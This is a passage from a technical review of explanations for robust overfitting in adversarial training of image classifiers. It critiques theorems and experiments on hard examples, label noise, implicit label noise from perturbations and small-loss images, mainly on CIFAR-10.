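No better bound of this general kind is possible. Paleka and Sanyal constructed a case in which points are spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions and a classifier can fit $1.01^d$ noisy labels while remaining robust almost everywhere. For $d$ = 3,072, the number of color values in a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 19 trillion labels. Points in that many dimensions are far enough apart for a classifier to enclose each wrong label in a small region that attacks on other points don't reach.

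Real networks do become vulnerable, so the cause must be how they fit wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues illustrate this with points on a number line that lie in short intervals around whole numbers. Each point's correct label depends on the binary digits of the nearest whole number. A classifier that uses only those digits must give the same label to a whole interval, so it can't fit an isolated wrong label. It ends up with no clean error and no error under attacks smaller than 1/4. A classifier made of arbitrary intervals can fit every wrong label and still have no clean error, but its error under attack is then at least 10%, however small the attack.

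Paleka and Sanyal give another example that may be closer to neural networks. All the data lie on a horizontal line, and the classifier fits a wrong label with a T-shaped region, whose narrow stem touches the line and whose wide bar sits just above it. The classifier still labels points on the line beneath the bar correctly, but a small upward push moves them into the bar, where it labels them incorrectly. Ordinary training doesn't correct the bar because it has no data there.

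That picture suits ordinary training better than adversarial training, which perturbs every training image in those directions and penalizes wrong answers on the perturbed images. A wide bar would raise the loss on all the correctly labeled training images beneath it. Some vulnerable space could remain between training images, but we can't tell how much from the example. Paleka and Sanyal conjecture, but do not prove, that networks with one hidden layer become vulnerable at realistic sample sizes when they fit wrong labels.

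### Hard examples with correct labels

Wrong labels are rare in CIFAR-10, so the hard-example view must also explain how fitting correctly labeled hard examples could reduce robustness. Liu and colleagues offer one result for linear classifiers and one for networks in general.

The linear classifier is a logistic regression that separates two classes. The data come in several groups. In group $k$, images of one class scatter around the point $r_k u$ and images of the other around $-r_k u$, where $u$ is a fixed direction. A small $r_k$ puts the two classes close together and makes the group hard. Liu and colleagues train the classifier on a single group, $l$, and test it on all groups under attacks of Euclidean length $\epsilon$. With many more dimensions than training images, the robust test error is very probably

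$$R(r_l,\epsilon)=\sum_k p_k\,\Pr\big(Z>r_k\,g(r_l)-\epsilon\big)$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of test images in group $k$, $Z$ is a standard normal variable, and $g(r_l)$ measures how well the learned direction lines up with $u$, where 1 is a perfect match. Easier training images give a higher $g$ and so a lower error.

Suppose a test group has $r$ = 2, and that training on easy images gives $g$ = 0.9 while training on hard ones gives $g$ = 0.5. Without an attack, the errors are 3.6% and 15.9%. At $\epsilon$ = 1 they are 21.2% and 50.0%, so the gap grows from 12 points to 29. Liu and colleagues state as a corollary that the gap increases with $\epsilon$, which would explain why hard examples matter more in adversarial training. In this example, however, the gap stops growing at $\epsilon$ = 1.4 and falls to 9 points at $\epsilon$ = 3, where both classifiers are wrong most of the time. The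 corollary therefore seems to need an upper limit on $\epsilon$.

Liu and colleagues also prove that, as training continues, the classifier approaches the one with the largest margin, meaning the greatest distance between the boundary and the nearest training images. Only those nearest images determine the boundary's position, and they also have the highest loss. This suggests that all images may shape the boundary at first, with the hard ones gradually coming to determine it later in training.

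The error formula doesn't support that account, though. It applies when there are so many dimensions that the largest-margin classifier puts every training image at the same distance from the boundary, so no small group of hard images can dominate the classifier. The formula describes a training set made up entirely of hard images, which carries a weaker signal, and doesn't show that hard images spoil a mixed set. The largest-margin classifier is also the same with or without an attack during training, so the linear model can't explain why adversarial training overfits and standard training doesn't.

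The result for general networks concerns the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest possible ratio between a change in a network's output and the change in the input that produced it. If the constant is large, a small perturbation may change the output a lot. For a network with $b$ parameters and outputs between −1 and 1, trained on $n$ images with $d$ color values each, the bound is approximately

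$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\gamma}{128}\sqrt{\frac{n\,d}{b\,c\,\log(4WJ/\gamma)}}\qquad\text{with}\qquad \gamma=\sigma_l^2+h^2-C$$

The term $\sigma_l^2$ measures how unpredictable the label is for a given image. $C$ is the mean squared error on perturbed training images. $h$ describes how far an attack can move the output on a training image for any network that fits the data this well, and it never decreases as $\epsilon$ grows. The constants $c$, $W$ and $J$ describe the data and the network. The bound therefore rises with difficulty and generally with the perturbation budget. It also rises as the network fits its training set more closely, which happens late in training.

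"Difficulty" here means an unpredictable label. That covers ambiguous and mislabeled images but leaves out atypical ones.

The bound is also too low to force real networks to be vulnerable. With $c$ and the logarithm both set to 1, it is less than 0.03 for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-18 with about 11 million parameters. Two CIFAR-10 images are typically around 20 apart in Euclidean distance when pixel values run from 0 to 1, so any network that outputs −1 for one and +1 for the other already needs a Lipschitz constant of about 0.1, which is above the bound.

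Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the 10,000 easiest, 10,000 random or 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images and estimated an upper bound on each network's Lipschitz constant.

| Upper limit on the Lipschitz constant (thousands) | $\epsilon$ = 2/255 | $\epsilon$ = 4/255 | $\epsilon$ = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest images | 59 | 61 | 145 |
| 10,000 random images | 290 | 800 | 936 |
| 10,000 hardest images | 724 | 1,176 | 5,672 |

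The estimate for hard images is 12 times that for easy ones at the smallest budget and 39 times at the largest. With Euclidean budgets, hard images again had the highest estimates, but these didn't rise steadily with $\epsilon$. The estimates are upper limits, so a higher one doesn't prove that the constant itself is higher. The estimate also rose during training on the easiest images, where robust test accuracy did not fall, so a rising estimate isn't enough to produce robust overfitting.

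### A model of memorized features

Lee and colleagues built a model in which hard images harm robustness through the features they lead a network to use. A robust feature favors the correct class with an average strength $\mu$ larger than the attack budget $\epsilon$, so an attack can weaken it but not reverse it on average. A non-robust feature has a strength $\beta\mu$ smaller than $\epsilon$, so an attack can reverse it. Normal images have one robust feature and many non-robust ones.

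Hard images lack the robust feature and instead have a memorization feature, which normal images lack. The memorization feature has strength $\mu$ on training images but only $\beta\mu$ on new ones, so a network that relies on it does well under attack in training and badly at test time.

Lee and colleagues then work out what a linear classifier learns from $N$ normal and $H$ hard images under adversarial training. It ignores the non-robust features and divides its weight between the other two:

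$$w_{\text{robust}}=\frac{N}{\sqrt{N^2+H^2}},\qquad w_{\text{memorization}}=\frac{H}{\sqrt{N^2+H^2}}$$

Adding hard training images shifts weight toward the memorization feature. By the paper's Theorem 6, this lowers both clean and robust accuracy on normal test images. By Theorem 7, it lowers robust accuracy on hard test images too, although it raises clean accuracy on them.

The proofs, however, depend on the classifier's bias $b$, a constant that it adds to every score before the sign of the score decides the class. In the formulas that Lee and colleagues derive, robust accuracy on normal test images equals

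$$\tfrac12\big[\Phi(\mu-\epsilon+g)+\Phi(\mu-\epsilon-g)\big]\qquad\text{with}\qquad g=\frac{b\sqrt{N^2+H^2}}{N}$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The number of hard images $H$ appears only in $g$, and $g$ is zero when $b$ is zero. Robust accuracy is then $\Phi(\mu-\epsilon)$ regardless of $H$. Lee and colleagues assume $b\neq0$ in the proofs, but the theorems themselves don't mention this condition.

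A normal image has no memorization feature, so shifting weight to that feature only shrinks the image's score. This can't change the score's sign unless the classifier also adds a fixed bias large enough to outweigh the score. The table shows robust accuracy on normal images for $\mu$ = 2, $\epsilon$ = 1 and $N$ = 40,000.

| Hard images in training | Robust accuracy, $b$ = 0 | Robust accuracy, $b$ = 0.5 |
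|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 81.2% |
| 10,000 | 84.1% | 81.1% |
| 40,000 | 84.1% | 78.6% |

Even with the bias, 10,000 hard images lower robust accuracy by less than 0.2 points. Nothing in the model would produce such a bias, because the two classes are equally common and mirror each other, and the optimization problem that gives the weights contains no bias term. Theorem 7 also depends on the bias, since without it robust accuracy on hard test images is the same for any number of hard training images above zero. A classifier that has a bias and has trained on very few hard images assigns nearly all hard test images to one class and gets about 50% right, and the decline in Theorem 7 starts from that level.

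The idea behind the model could still be right. In Lee and colleagues' formulas, an attack can change a feature only in images that already have it. Suppose an attack can also push the memorization feature of a normal test image from zero to $\epsilon$ in the wrong direction. With $b = 0$, adding 10,000 hard images then lowers robust accuracy from 84.1% to 77.3% while clean accuracy stays at 97.7%, which closely resembles robust overfitting.

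But attacks during training would ordinarily have the same freedom. In that case, the classifier gives the memorization feature no weight until hard images make up more than half of the training set, and the effect disappears. So the model produces a realistic loss of robustness only if attacks can exploit memorized features at test time but not during training. That might well be true of deep networks, but it is close to what needs explaining.

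### Wrong labels under adversarial training

Experiments with deliberately wrong labels avoid some of these theoretical problems, although many of them used ordinary training, which is more prone than adversarial training to fit wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST and trained one network normally and another adversarially. The normally trained network reached 100% training accuracy. The adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels.

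Sanyal and colleagues conclude that robust training avoids memorizing some label noise. Of MNIST's 60,000 training images, about 9,000 would have received random labels, and about 8,100 of those labels would have been wrong. The adversarially trained network still fitted nearly 90% of them.

Adversarial training also makes it harder to fit unusual images with correct labels. The CIFAR-10 training images that an adversarially trained network got wrong had higher memorization values than average for their class. Networks trained against stronger attacks fit fewer images. A ResNet-50's accuracy on clean training images was 99.98% with ordinary training, 97.23% with adversarial training at a Euclidean perturbation budget of 0.25, and 86.03% at a budget of 1.

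*Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) builds on an earlier finding that the number of PGD steps needed to attack an image successfully is a good measure of how robust the network is at that image. A truck mislabeled "ship" usually sits among correctly labeled trucks, so even if the network answers "ship" for it, a step or two should be enough to change the answer back to "truck". Zhu and colleagues use the number of steps to separate correctly labeled images from mislabeled ones, according to the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020).

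Adversarial training appears to resist wrong labels, but it often fits them anyway if training goes on long enough. Paleka and Sanyal cite Zhu and colleagues as showing that it does not memorize label noise, which is too strong as a general statement given the MNIST result and the random labels that Yinpeng Dong and colleagues' TRADES networks memorized. According to *Nrat*, a paper on adversarial training with mislabeled data, performance typically degrades as the share of wrong labels rises, although the method in *NoiLin* injects wrong labels to improve adversarial training.

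The harm a wrong label does to robustness depends heavily on which image has it. Paleka and Sanyal used ordinary training to make ResNet-34 networks fit every label in CIFAR-10N, where about 9% of the labels are human errors. They trained other networks on the original labels and on labels with the same rate of uniformly random errors. Under PGD attacks, the network trained on human errors was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels, while the network trained on random errors was clearly less robust. Random errors also did more harm than human ones on CIFAR-100, where the human error rate was about 40%.

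The images that people mislabeled had higher memorization values than average, which suggests that they belong to rare subpopulations. Paleka and Sanyal use a simple model to show why such errors would harm robustness less. In the model, half of the data comes from a few common groups and half from a much larger number of rare ones. If errors are uniform, every common group soon contains a wrong label, and a large share of the data becomes vulnerable. If the same number of errors falls only on rare groups, a classifier can fit them all and stay robust on nearly all other data, because each wrong label makes only a tiny group vulnerable.

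Paleka and Sanyal prove that uniform errors, by contrast, cause at least half the error under attack that a saboteur could cause by choosing which images to mislabel. This holds when the attack is twice as large in the uniform case and the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor.

This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' adversarial training experiments, in which giving random labels to the 5,000 easiest CIFAR-10 images harmed robustness far more than giving them to the 5,000 hardest.

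Randomizing the labels on hard images under TRADES lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 points but robust accuracy by no more than 0.8 points. The true labels on these images therefore seem to matter mainly for clean accuracy, with TRADES as well as PGD training.

This leaves open whether fitting hard images does any damage. If it does, the damage comes from fitting them at all and is about the same with true or random labels. If fitting them is harmless, randomizing their labels would also change little. Only training without these images can show which is true. Lee and colleagues favor the view that fitting them does damage. In their model, random labels give the memorization feature the wrong weight but not zero weight, so the vulnerability remains.

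A third interpretation uses the implicit label noise that Chengyu Dong and colleagues describe. If this noise mostly affects images that were already hard, the attack would have destroyed most of the information in their labels, and replacing those labels with random ones would lose little more.

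## The view that the perturbation makes the label wrong

Hard-example explanations attribute robust overfitting to something unusual in the original photograph, whereas Chengyu Dong and colleagues attribute it to what the attack does to the photograph. Suppose that 98 out of 100 people would call a photograph a cat, but only 88 would after an attack. The training procedure still labels the attacked photograph "cat" with complete certainty. Dong and colleagues call this mismatch implicit label noise and blame it for robust overfitting, which would then be the ordinary overfitting that noisy labels cause.

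### From a shifted image to a noisy label

Chengyu Dong and colleagues treat the true label of an image as uncertain. For an image $x$, $P(Y|x)$ is the probability of each class, which we can read as the share of people who would choose it. The dataset assigns the label $\tilde{Y}$. Dong and colleagues assume that the annotators of the clean dataset make no errors, so the assigned labels follow the true probabilities.

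An attack turns $x$ into $x'$, whose true label $Y'$ has distribution $P(Y'|x')$. Adversarial training gives $x'$ the label of $x$, so the assigned labels still follow $P(Y|x)$. If the attack changes the true label distribution, the assigned labels do not follow $P(Y'|x')$.

Total variation distance measures the size of the mismatch. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the classes,

$$\|P-Q\|_{TV}=\tfrac12\sum_j|P_j-Q_j|$$

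The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no class in common. If the cat photograph goes from 98% "cat" and 2% "dog" to 88% and 12%, the distance is 0.10.

Lemma 4.1 of the paper gives a minimum for this distance in an idealized case. The attacker knows the true probabilities and takes one step of length $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the probability of the labeled class $y$ fastest. Then

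$$\|P(Y|x)-P(Y'|x')\|_{TV}\ \ge\ \frac{\epsilon}{2}\big(1-f(x)_y\big)\frac{\sigma_m}{L}-\frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\sigma_M$$

Here $f(x)_y$ is the true probability of the labeled class before the attack, and $L$ limits how fast that probability can change as the image changes. $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are the smallest and largest curvatures of the probability within $\epsilon$ of the image (eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives). The first term estimates how far the probability falls if it keeps falling at its initial rate, and the second allows for the slope leveling off.

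Lemma 4.2 turns the distance into a share of wrong labels. Let $p_e$ be the share of the $N$ training images whose assigned label differs from a true label drawn at random from the true probabilities. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$p_e\ \ge\ \bar{D}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where $\bar{D}$ is the total variation distance between the assigned and the true label probabilities, averaged over all images. If an image is 88% "cat" and its assigned label is always "cat", the two must disagree at least 12% of the time. The square root allows for chance in a finite dataset.

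Theorem 4.3 combines the lemmas. It uses a quantity that Chengyu Dong and colleagues call data quality, $q$, which is the average true probability of the assigned label over the clean training set. For the perturbed training set,

$$p_e\ \ge\ \frac{\epsilon}{2}(1-q)\frac{\sigma_m}{L}-\frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\sigma_M-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Chengyu Dong and colleagues predict from this formula that label noise grows with the perturbation budget and shrinks as data quality rises.

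Their Example 4.1 shows how small shifts in probabilities could add up. In it, the training images are identical and certainly cats, and an attack leaves each one 90% "cat", with the remaining 10% spread evenly over the other nine classes. The total variation distance is 0.10. For 50,000 images and $\delta$ = 0.05, the correction for chance is about 0.006, so by Lemma 4.2 the noise is at least 9.4%. That is as much noise as mislabeling about 4,700 images would cause, although every image still looks like a cat.

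### Overfitting on a fixed set of perturbed images

If the perturbed images carry noisy labels, a network should overfit to them even without an attack during training. Chengyu Dong and colleagues tested this on 5,000 random CIFAR-10 training images. They perturbed each image once, using a ten-step PGD attack on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, and kept the original labels. They then trained a new network, WRN-28-5, on this fixed set for 1,000 epochs without further attacks.

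The new network overfitted prominently when the perturbation budget was relatively large, such as 16/255, but did not overfit on the same number of clean images. The set of perturbed images was fixed, so the attack did not adapt to the network during training. Something in those images, combined with their original labels, is enough to produce overfitting.

As a control, Chengyu Dong and colleagues added random Gaussian noise to the images instead of adversarial perturbations. They made the noise strong enough (up to 80/255) for test error to be comparable, and the network did not overfit. They conclude that an attack distorts the true label probabilities and random noise does not.

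The control fits the theory less well than they suggest. Noise of 80/255 is nearly a third of the full color range, and CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so people would very likely be less sure what many of these pictures show. Under Example 4.1, this kind of evenly spread loss of certainty counts as label noise. By that definition the Gaussian images should have noisy labels too, yet there was no overfitting. Direction may explain the difference, since an attack, unlike random noise, pushes a cat toward whichever class the network most easily confuses with cats.

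A perturbation can also change how a network classifies an image without changing what people see in it. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work by Ilyas and colleagues that traces adversarial vulnerability to patterns that predict the class well but can be reversed by a small perturbation. If an attack adds dog-like patterns of this kind to an image of a cat, a network that trains on the altered image learns to associate them with "cat". It would then make mistakes on real dogs, even if every person still saw a cat in the training image. The fixed-set experiment can't distinguish this effect from a change in the true label.

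*On robust overfitting* (2023) repeats the test at successive points in adversarial training. It uses the network saved at each point to perturb the training set, then gives a fresh network ordinary training on the perturbed set. From about the point where robust overfitting begins, the fresh networks have higher test error. The same pattern appears on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet, though on the reduced ImageNet both robust overfitting and the higher test error begin earlier.

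Perturbations from late in training are therefore worse to train on than early ones, even with the same budget and labels. Theorem 4.3 doesn't predict this, since nothing in its formula changes during training. Chengyu Dong and colleagues also have a version for real networks, which replaces $q$ with the network's average confidence on clean training images. That confidence ordinarily rises during training, so the guaranteed minimum amount of noise falls just when the perturbed images become more harmful. The noise itself may not fall, but the theory gives no reason for it to rise.

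### Perturbation budget and data quality

Chengyu Dong and colleagues tested both predictions of their theorem with PGD training. On 5,000 random images, robust overfitting grew with the budget and did not occur at a budget of zero. Yu and colleagues found the same dependence in networks trained on full datasets. They tested budgets from 0 to 10/255 per pixel value, as well as Euclidean budgets, and never saw robust overfitting under a weak attack. They use the result to support a rival explanation, based on the loss on the training images.

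To measure data quality, Chengyu Dong and colleagues estimated the true probability of each image's label. They adversarially trained ten ResNet-18 networks, took each at its most robust checkpoint, and averaged the probabilities the networks gave to the label on the clean image. Robust overfitting at 8/255 shrank when they trained only on the images ranked highest by this average.

This measure of quality actually reflects how easy an image is for adversarially trained networks. A sharp photograph of an unusual bird, which every person would label correctly, could rank near the bottom. The experiment therefore fits the hard-example view equally well, because under that view removing hard images should also reduce overfitting. Ranking images by how much people agree on their labels would separate the two explanations, because it would keep the unusual bird and drop the blurred cat.

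### Robust error that falls again

Chengyu Dong and colleagues also draw evidence from much longer training runs. In ordinary training with many wrong labels, test error sometimes falls, rises, and then falls again if training continues, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. Rice and colleagues had regarded this as separate from robust overfitting, where the error seemed only to get worse. But if label noise causes robust overfitting, adversarial training should also show the second fall.

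With PGD training on CIFAR-10 and a constant learning rate, the robust test error of a WRN-28-5 fell, rose, and began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs, five times the length of the runs in which Rice and colleagues described robust overfitting. In a narrower, medium-sized version of the network, the error rose but did not fall again, and in a small one it never rose. Ordinary training with noisy labels shows the same dependence on network size. The second fall also appeared with other architectures, although it came later for the older VGG-11.

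The second fall appeared under learning rate schedules that raised and lowered the rate gradually or lowered it along a cosine curve. It did not appear within 1,000 epochs under a schedule with sudden cuts at epochs 100 and 500. Chengyu Dong and colleagues suggest that the very small learning rate after the cuts only delays it. That is plausible, but most researchers study robust overfitting with sudden cuts, so the parallel is weakest in the standard case.

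Double descent is suggestive evidence at best. Chengyu Dong and colleagues say only that it often requires substantial label noise, so it could have other causes. Even if noise is the cause here, we can't tell from a rise and fall in test error whether the noise comes from the perturbation or from images that were already ambiguous.

### Gaps in the proof

The theorem doesn't show that the noise must exist, which would have made it stronger evidence than these experiments. If the label of every clean image is certain, so that $q$ = 1, the leading term is zero and the other two are negative, so the noise could be zero under the theorem. The cats in Example 4.1 also have certain labels, yet the example ends with at least 9.4% noise. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives only a minimum, but the example assumes the 10% shift, and the theorem can't establish it.

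CIFAR-10's labels aren't perfect. The human judgments in CIFAR-10H suggest that $q$ is roughly 0.95, so the leading term is positive but has a factor of only 0.05.

The bound also rises with $\epsilon$ only up to $(1-q)\sigma_m/(L\sigma_M)$ and is no longer positive at twice that value, even before the correction for chance. So the theorem supports the claim that noise increases with the budget, but only for small enough budgets. The stated formula measures $\epsilon$ as a Euclidean distance. For the usual limit on each color value, the curvature term must be multiplied by a further factor. The proof gives this factor as the square root of the number of color values, about 55, but squaring the inequality in the proof gives the full number, 3,072.

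A more basic problem is that $\sigma_m$ must be positive, which means that the probability of "cat" must curve upward in every direction around the image, like the inside of a bowl. The proof compares the image with the nearest point where that probability reaches 1. That point is a maximum, where a smooth surface can only be flat or curve downward. If the maximum lies within the budget, the requirement is impossible to meet. If it lies outside, $\sigma_m$ doesn't describe the space between the image and the maximum, which is where the proof uses it.

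Measuring the size of the curvature and ignoring its sign probably wouldn't do much to repair the step. An image has 3,072 color values, and many changes to them, such as a faint tint in one corner, barely affect what the picture shows. The smallest curvature would therefore be close to zero, and so would the guaranteed noise.

An earlier step of the proof is still correct. If the true probability of the labeled class falls with slope $s$ at the image, the total variation distance is at least $\tfrac12(\epsilon s-\tfrac12\sigma_M\epsilon^2)$. An attack therefore changes the true label probabilities if they are sensitive to small changes in the image, but this step doesn't establish how sensitive they are.

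### From the ideal attacker to a real network

Real attacks are designed to raise the loss of a particular network, and a perturbation that fools the network may not change the true probabilities of the labels. Chengyu Dong and colleagues argue that, after enough adversarial training, the network's own probabilities come close to the true ones, so an attack that changes the network's probabilities would also change the true ones.

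Their Lemma 4.4 groups the training images into $M$ balls of radius $\rho\epsilon$, where $\rho$ is at least 1. Inside a ball, the images should be similar enough for their labels to give an estimate of the true probabilities, much as a poll does. With $K$ classes, the distance between the network's probabilities and the true ones is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa MK}{2N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}+\Big(\big(\tfrac32-\tfrac1K\big)L_\theta+L\Big)\rho\epsilon$$

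with probability at least $1-\delta$. $L_\theta$ limits how quickly the network's probabilities change, as $L$ does for the true ones, and $\kappa$ sets how many images the guarantee covers. With $\kappa$ = 2 it covers about half of them.

A total variation distance can't exceed 1, so the lemma is informative only if this sum is smaller than 1. For CIFAR-10, with $\kappa$ = 2 and $\delta$ = 0.05, the first term is below 1 only if there are fewer than about 1,360 balls, or an average of more than about 37 images per ball. But at $\rho$ = 1 and the usual budget, two images share a ball only if none of their color values differ by more than 16/255. Different photographs are almost never that close, so nearly every image needs its own ball, $M$ is close to 50,000, and the first term is about 6.

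Larger balls reduce the first term but increase the second. Suppose a ball is wide enough to contain a clear cat and a clear truck, and the network classifies both confidently. $L$ and $L_\theta$ must then be large enough for the probabilities to go from one extreme to the other within the ball, which makes the second term exceed 1. Only balls that hold dozens of images from a single class would avoid this.

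More data would help in principle. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates that the images of one CIFAR-10 class vary in only about 10 to 20 dimensions, far fewer than the 3,072 dimensions of pixel space. But even in 20 dimensions, halving the typical distance between neighboring images would take around a million times as many images.

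Salvatore and colleagues also give a reason to doubt the lemma's conclusion. They found that the inputs an ordinary, non-robust network confidently assigns to a class vary in about 3,060 dimensions, and that almost all of these inputs are unrecognizable to a person. Adversarially trained networks did better, but even the most robust ones remained far from human judgment. If a network's probabilities were close to the true ones on perturbed images, an attack that changed its answer from "cat" to "dog" would usually have turned the picture into one of a dog. We can ask people whether this happens.

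### What people see at 8/255

Researchers usually assume that the perturbation never makes the label wrong. They chose small perturbation budgets so that an attack would not change an example's true class, and Salvatore and colleagues say that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool humans.

Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2020 that a perturbation within the usual limits can change an image's correct label. They used MNIST, where researchers commonly allow each gray value to change by up to 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each of 100 digits, a program found a similar image of a different digit and moved the original toward it as far as the limit allowed. Forty people then labeled the results. At least 70% of them agreed on a new digit for 21 of the 100 images at a limit of 0.3, and for 37 at 0.4. When one of the researchers edited images by hand within the 0.4 limit, the rate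 was 88%.

Those budgets are about ten times the one for CIFAR-10, and Tramèr and colleagues designed the changes to alter what people see, which training attacks are not designed to do. For natural images, Tramèr and colleagues rely on other studies, which report that a change of 16/255 can make a cat look like a shower curtain and that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10. All of these changes are larger than 8/255, but the 16/255 change matches the budget in the fixed-set experiment, so wrong labels are more plausible there than in ordinary adversarial training.

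Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence at 8/255 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a very large network that correctly classified 73.71% of CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack, a record at the time. Three team members and GPT-4 then labeled the 2,629 perturbed images that the network got wrong. The team called an image valid if two of the four labeled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence.

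| CIFAR-10 test images under attack | Number |
|---|---|
| Network correct | 7,371 |
| Network wrong, label still valid | 1,902 |
| Network wrong, label no longer valid | 727 |

In 39% of the 727 invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Some of these images show features of a bird, a deer or a dog that their originals lack. The other invalid images had become too unclear to recognize. If people would have labeled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues also extrapolated how robust accuracy grows with model size and data, and that curve flattens near 90% too.

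These results give a rough estimate of label noise as Chengyu Dong and colleagues define it. An overall accuracy of 90.46% means that the three people were right on about 64% of the 2,629 images. Bartoldson and colleagues report that this was 25% lower than on the clean versions, so people also got more than a tenth of the clean versions wrong. The attack therefore caused only some of their errors, on roughly 6% of the whole test set. By this estimate, the 10% shift in Example 4.1 is somewhat high for CIFAR-10 but not absurd.

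A typical training run probably has less of this noise. Bartoldson and colleagues attacked an exceptionally robust network, and they cite Gaziv and colleagues' finding that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily. Attacks on an ordinary ResNet-18, with a robust accuracy near 50%, probably fool people less often. The images also came from the test set and were perturbed with AutoAttack, which is stronger than the attack used in training. The evidence is also limited, since the panel had only three colleagues and the paper shows only one example of a training attack, a horse that looks like either a horse or a dog after ten steps of PGD.

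Later human evidence is more limited. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes an informal test in which an audience looked at two images perturbed within 8/255 and chose from a short list of classes. Most people took a house for a road and a sea for a mountain, as the network did. Because the two images were picked for the attack's success, they can show that such a perturbation can change the class people see, but not how often it does. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) includes a larger survey, with 50 images per participant and budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, but participants judged whether an image had been altered, and people can notice a perturbation without doubting the class.

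### The best reply

A defender can answer that these studies test whether people change their minds about a picture, when the argument requires only that they become slightly less certain. A slight loss of certainty on every image adds up. The estimate of 6% assumes that the attack had no effect on the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly. If people lost 5 points of certainty on each of those, the total would be close to 10%.

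This is a fair point about the amount of noise, but it makes the harm harder to explain. Wrong labels usually cause overfitting because they conflict with the labels of similar images, so a network has to memorize them individually. In Example 4.1, the labels don't conflict because all the images are identical and labeled "cat", so the network can fit them with one simple rule, without memorizing any of them. The network will be overconfident, but equally so for every cat, and this doesn't change which class it ranks first.

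The reply therefore works better if the attack also creates conflicts, which it may well do. An attack moves cats toward dogs and dogs toward cats, so some perturbed cats and dogs will look alike to the network but have different labels. To fit both, the network has to memorize which is which. Random noise doesn't move the two classes toward each other, which would explain why the Gaussian images caused no overfitting. Such conflicts would also fit Lee and colleagues' finding that the hard classes in CIFAR-10 are mostly animals, which are easy to confuse with one another.

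Some evidence suggests that attacks push people toward a particular class too. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), people saw perturbed images briefly and had to choose between two classes that were both wrong. They chose the attack's target class more often than chance, so the perturbation did more than make the image harder to recognize. The effect was significant only when they answered quickly.

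In this form, the explanation no longer depends on what people see. Two perturbed images can conflict for a network because of the patterns it relies on, even if any person could easily tell the cat from the dog. But then the label "cat" is still correct, and the theorems about true label probabilities don't apply. The explanation becomes close to the view of Yinpeng Dong and colleagues that, near a class boundary, a network can't be as certain as one-hot labels require without memorizing. Both accounts predict that softer labels should reduce robust overfitting, so Chengyu Dong and colleagues designed a method that replaces the one-hot label with a mixture of that label and the predictions of an adversarially trained network.

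## The view that small-loss examples do the damage

Yu and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting comes from images the network fits easily despite the attack. When they left out the images with the lowest loss, robust test accuracy stopped declining. When they left out the images with the highest loss, it fell about as much as it did with all the images included, although the decline should have been smaller if fitting difficult or badly labeled images were the cause.

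### Training losses under weak and strong attacks

Yu and colleagues varied the perturbation budget and saw robust overfitting only under strong attacks. They then compared the losses on the perturbed training images in these runs, using a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Most images had a small loss at small budgets, while at large budgets many had a small loss and many others a large one. They found the same contrast on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with a larger network, and with Euclidean budgets.

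Yu and colleagues argue that a strong attack should produce large losses, so the unusual images are the ones whose loss stays small. As the network becomes more robust, an attack with a fixed budget becomes weaker relative to it. They suggest that some perturbed images eventually become so easy that training on them does harm.

A small loss can't be harmful by itself, though. Training under a weak attack uses mostly small-loss images and causes no robust overfitting, and a small loss under attack is the aim of adversarial training. The proposal still needs an explanation of why small losses would be harmful only when the attack is strong.

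### Removing images by their current loss

The main evidence comes from CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. In each run, Yu and colleagues ignored every perturbed image whose loss fell within a chosen range. An image could return to training when its loss left that range. Robust test accuracy still declined clearly when they removed large-loss images, but not when they removed small-loss images. They got similar results on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with the larger WRN-34-10 network, and with a Euclidean budget.

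Yu and colleagues removed small-loss images from the start of training but large-loss images only from about epoch 100, to keep the optimization stable. An untrained network gives each of the ten classes a probability of about 10%, which is a loss of 2.3, so removing all large-loss images at the start would have left almost nothing to train on. But the different start times weaken the comparison. By epoch 100, the network trained without small-loss images had been kept from fitting any image closely, while the other had trained normally on every image.

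A further experiment partly answers this objection. Yu and colleagues separated the small-loss images that already had a small loss before the learning rate dropped at epoch 100 from those that reached one only afterwards, and found that the second group was mainly responsible for the decline. Removing these images can't have affected the network before epoch 100, because the group did not exist until then.

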